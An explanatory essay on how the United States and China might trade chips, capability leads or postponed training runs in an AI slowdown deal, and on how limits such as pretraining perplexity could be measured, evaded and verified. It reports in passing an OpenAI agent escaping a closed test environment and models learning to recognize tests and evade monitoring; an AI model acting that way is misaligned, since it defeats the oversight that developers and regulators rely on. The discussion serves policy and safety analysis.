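The Shenzhen pledge on military AI required little of either country. An agreement to limit AI more broadly would require more, and each side would need something to trade. The United States could offer to give up some of its lead in capability, provide access to its advanced AI chips, forgo training runs that its companies have not yet started, or slow its pace of development.

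### Why a lead is hard to give up

The United States gave up its Pershing IIs by destroying them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for a company to delete a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. But the company's researchers would still know how they had trained the model and could train another like it, probably for less, since they would not have to repeat their failed experiments. The United States could instead end its lead by sharing the knowledge with China, much as Reagan offered to share SDI, but then both countries would have the more dangerous systems.

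An AI lead also becomes more valuable while a country holds it as a bargaining chip. Unlike a missile in storage, which costs money to keep, an AI model earns money from customers and helps with research on the next model. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht says researchers increasingly find that their models help them develop better ones faster. His colleague Scott Singer adds that American AI companies have become central to the government's national security work. Advanced AI already has outside supporters, which the sea-launched cruise missile program took years to gain.

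The lead also belongs to companies. West Germany's ownership of its Pershing IAs held up the INF Treaty until Kohl agreed to eliminate them, and an American president would have to deal with several competing owners. Leicht points out that some of the industry does not support a slowdown, and that the danger would be almost as great if even one major developer refused. The companies may not be free to agree among themselves either, since some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop them. Congress could set limits by law, but in September Leicht thought it unlikely to act in time, and Trump had shown no interest.

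### Throttling for pacing

AI chips are easier to bargain with because they are physical objects and American officials already decide which ones China may buy. The government can approve, reduce or stop sales, and later reverse its decision, without requiring a company to give up knowledge it already has.

Simon Goldstein and Salib want Washington to use this kind of control by threatening to throttle China's supply unless China joins a mutual pacing deal. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so the deal would have to restrain both countries.

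Whether a deal would keep China in second place depends on what it limits. Suppose American AI scores 100 on some scale of capability, Chinese AI scores 90, and both improve by 10 points a year, which puts China one year behind. A deal could limit speed or set a ceiling:

- **A speed limit of 5 points a year:** The gap stays at 10 points, but China now needs two years to cover it.
- **A ceiling of 110 points:** The United States reaches the ceiling after one year and China after two, and from then on they are equal.

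A common speed limit would therefore make the American lead last longer, while a common ceiling would eventually end it. Moscow made a similar distinction when it rejected a freeze in 1967, while it was behind in offensive missiles, but later agreed to equal ceilings at Vladivostok. If Goldstein and Salib are right about China, Washington would probably have to offer a ceiling. McGuire wants an agreement that preserves the lead, and would object.

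If the United States offered chips in exchange for China slowing its AI development, China would gain more of the hardware it needs for that development and would keep it if the deal collapsed. Renting computing power to Chinese companies would avoid part of this problem, because the owner of a data center can see how much a customer uses and can cut the customer off. Beijing would also know that its companies could be monitored and cut off, and it is already trying to do without American chips.

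### How long the leverage lasts

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, compares two possible policies for Washington. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent computing power from large American cloud providers. Under a strict one, the United States would enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw China's licenses for the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

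| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China struggles to make its own chips | 2030, if China succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China's chip industry struggles, strict enforcement of the controls more than triples the American advantage in 2030, from 5 times to 17. If it succeeds, the advantage is between 3 and 5 times, depending on the policy chosen, and an American offer to relax the controls would be worth much less to Beijing. The United States therefore has more to trade before China can make its own chips, as it did with MIRVs before the Soviet Union could build them.

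The two American camps draw opposite conclusions from this. Anthropic and many hawks argue that the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing power. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, was a prominent member of the other camp, which thinks tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance. That camp would rather keep China dependent on American hardware and hopes the dependence gives Washington leverage.

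Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and keeps changing its technology advisers. That would be a poor basis for Goldstein and Salib's plan, because China would go on building its own industry and would have little reason to believe either a threat to cut supplies or a promise to restore them.

The threat also depends on closing indirect routes to the chips, because a buyer who can get the same chips through a neighboring country will not pay much for a license. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. In late November, they restricted it and six other companies in Southeast Asia. That month's new export rules also closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centers abroad.

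Some supporters of a slowdown would be reluctant to trade export controls at all, because they think the United States can safely slow down only if something else holds China back, and for now the controls do that. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills intended to restrain China while American companies take more care. On this view, Washington could not safely give up the controls until it trusted the agreement. It might relax them in stages as China complied, but the first stage would have to be large enough to interest Beijing.

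### Promising not to start

A company could agree to postpone a training run it has not begun. The run has no customers, no government office depends on it, and the company would keep everything it already has. Its rival would not have to face the system it would have feared most, and the company could start the run later if the rival cheated. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited lasers and other missile defenses that neither had built.

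American companies made several offers of this kind in late 2026, mostly to each other. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though Amodei thought progress would still seem fast. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

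Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

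In September, OpenAI unilaterally stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after one of its AI agents got out of a closed test environment. According to Constantin, the company said this came "at a real competitive cost". It now argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. The pause shows that a leading developer can hold back without a deal, at least briefly and after a fright, but a company might not want to do so often if it loses ground to competitors.

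Anthropic has its own version of negotiating from strength. Amodei says it can improve the industry by succeeding with responsible practices that competitors then copy. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei's account of recruiting supports the second point, since a responsible company could attract recruits without having the most capable model.

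China's first response came after Amodei's September essay, when its foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflected fear of American containment more than a fixed position, and that China may reconsider as its companies see evidence of serious risk in their own models. The American offers have given China little to consider so far, because none specified what it would get for joining.

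### Measuring a limit

Leicht says the industry must first agree on what to limit. It could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, or how companies divide their resources between serving customers and building new systems. Pachocki's proposal starts from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from a very large body of text.

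Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that improvements in log-perplexity explain much of the progress in AI. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors judge its progress. He expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity per token is not directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 16. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no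 better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this is a minor problem, because a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks such as writing code and get rewards for doing them well.

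In his comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks a company could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. Anyone would notice this trick, but to find subtler ones, auditors might have to read the training programs and data. They might then have to train the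 model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

A limit on pretraining could even make AI less safe. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused discoveries would pile up. Someone could steal or leak them, and a company that broke the limit could use them to return quickly to near its original path. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would raise *G*, the gain from successful cheating, so an agreement would need better monitoring the longer it lasted. The same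 discoveries would make a threat to resume development more believable, which might discourage the other side from cheating first.

Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a flawed standard would gain some time and companies could improve it. They would prefer to limit research on training methods too, because they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on pretraining alone would come too late.

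Kaplan would add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine them with Amodei's proposal that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using their most advanced internal models to develop stronger AI. These measures track the danger more closely than perplexity does, but they are harder for an outsider to check.

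### What outsiders can check

Singer describes the science of verifying AI limits as "nascent" and says it isn't clear what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development. Some limits are already much easier to check than others.

| Limit on | What outsiders could check now | What they might miss |
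|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Their location and approximate size, by satellite | What the computers inside are doing |
| AI chips | Licensed exports | Smuggled chips, rented chips and those that China makes itself |
| Training runs | A company's own records, if it shares them | Runs that the company leaves out of its records |
| Capabilities | The results of tests on a finished model | Models that the company keeps to itself |
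| The pace of research | What evaluators inside the company can see | Discoveries that nobody has used yet |

Satellites would help more with verifying a limit on total computing power than a limit on particular training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models available, according to 凤凰网科技. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time, about 29,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A company that owned several hundred thousand chips could fit the run in among its ordinary work without any change that satellites could see.

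An evaluator can test a finished model without learning how the company trained it. But Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested or trained, and expects the main current methods of auditing their behavior to become less reliable. An agreement that depended on these tests could therefore become harder to verify as the systems it covered became more dangerous.

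Checking the pace of research requires people inside the companies. Anthropic has proposed tracking the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set of figures and a plan for evaluators from several outside organizations to verify such measures, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

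An early trial of this approach ran into the problem that Coe and Vaynman had found in weapons inspections. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen that evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

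The arrangement could still be useful in an agreement, because it let outsiders see secrets and report a conclusion without revealing them. An American regulator might accept METR's conclusion, but China would have to either trust an American nonprofit's judgment of an American company or send its own evaluators, who would learn the secrets Anthropic had removed from the report. The United States would face the same choice about Chinese laboratories.
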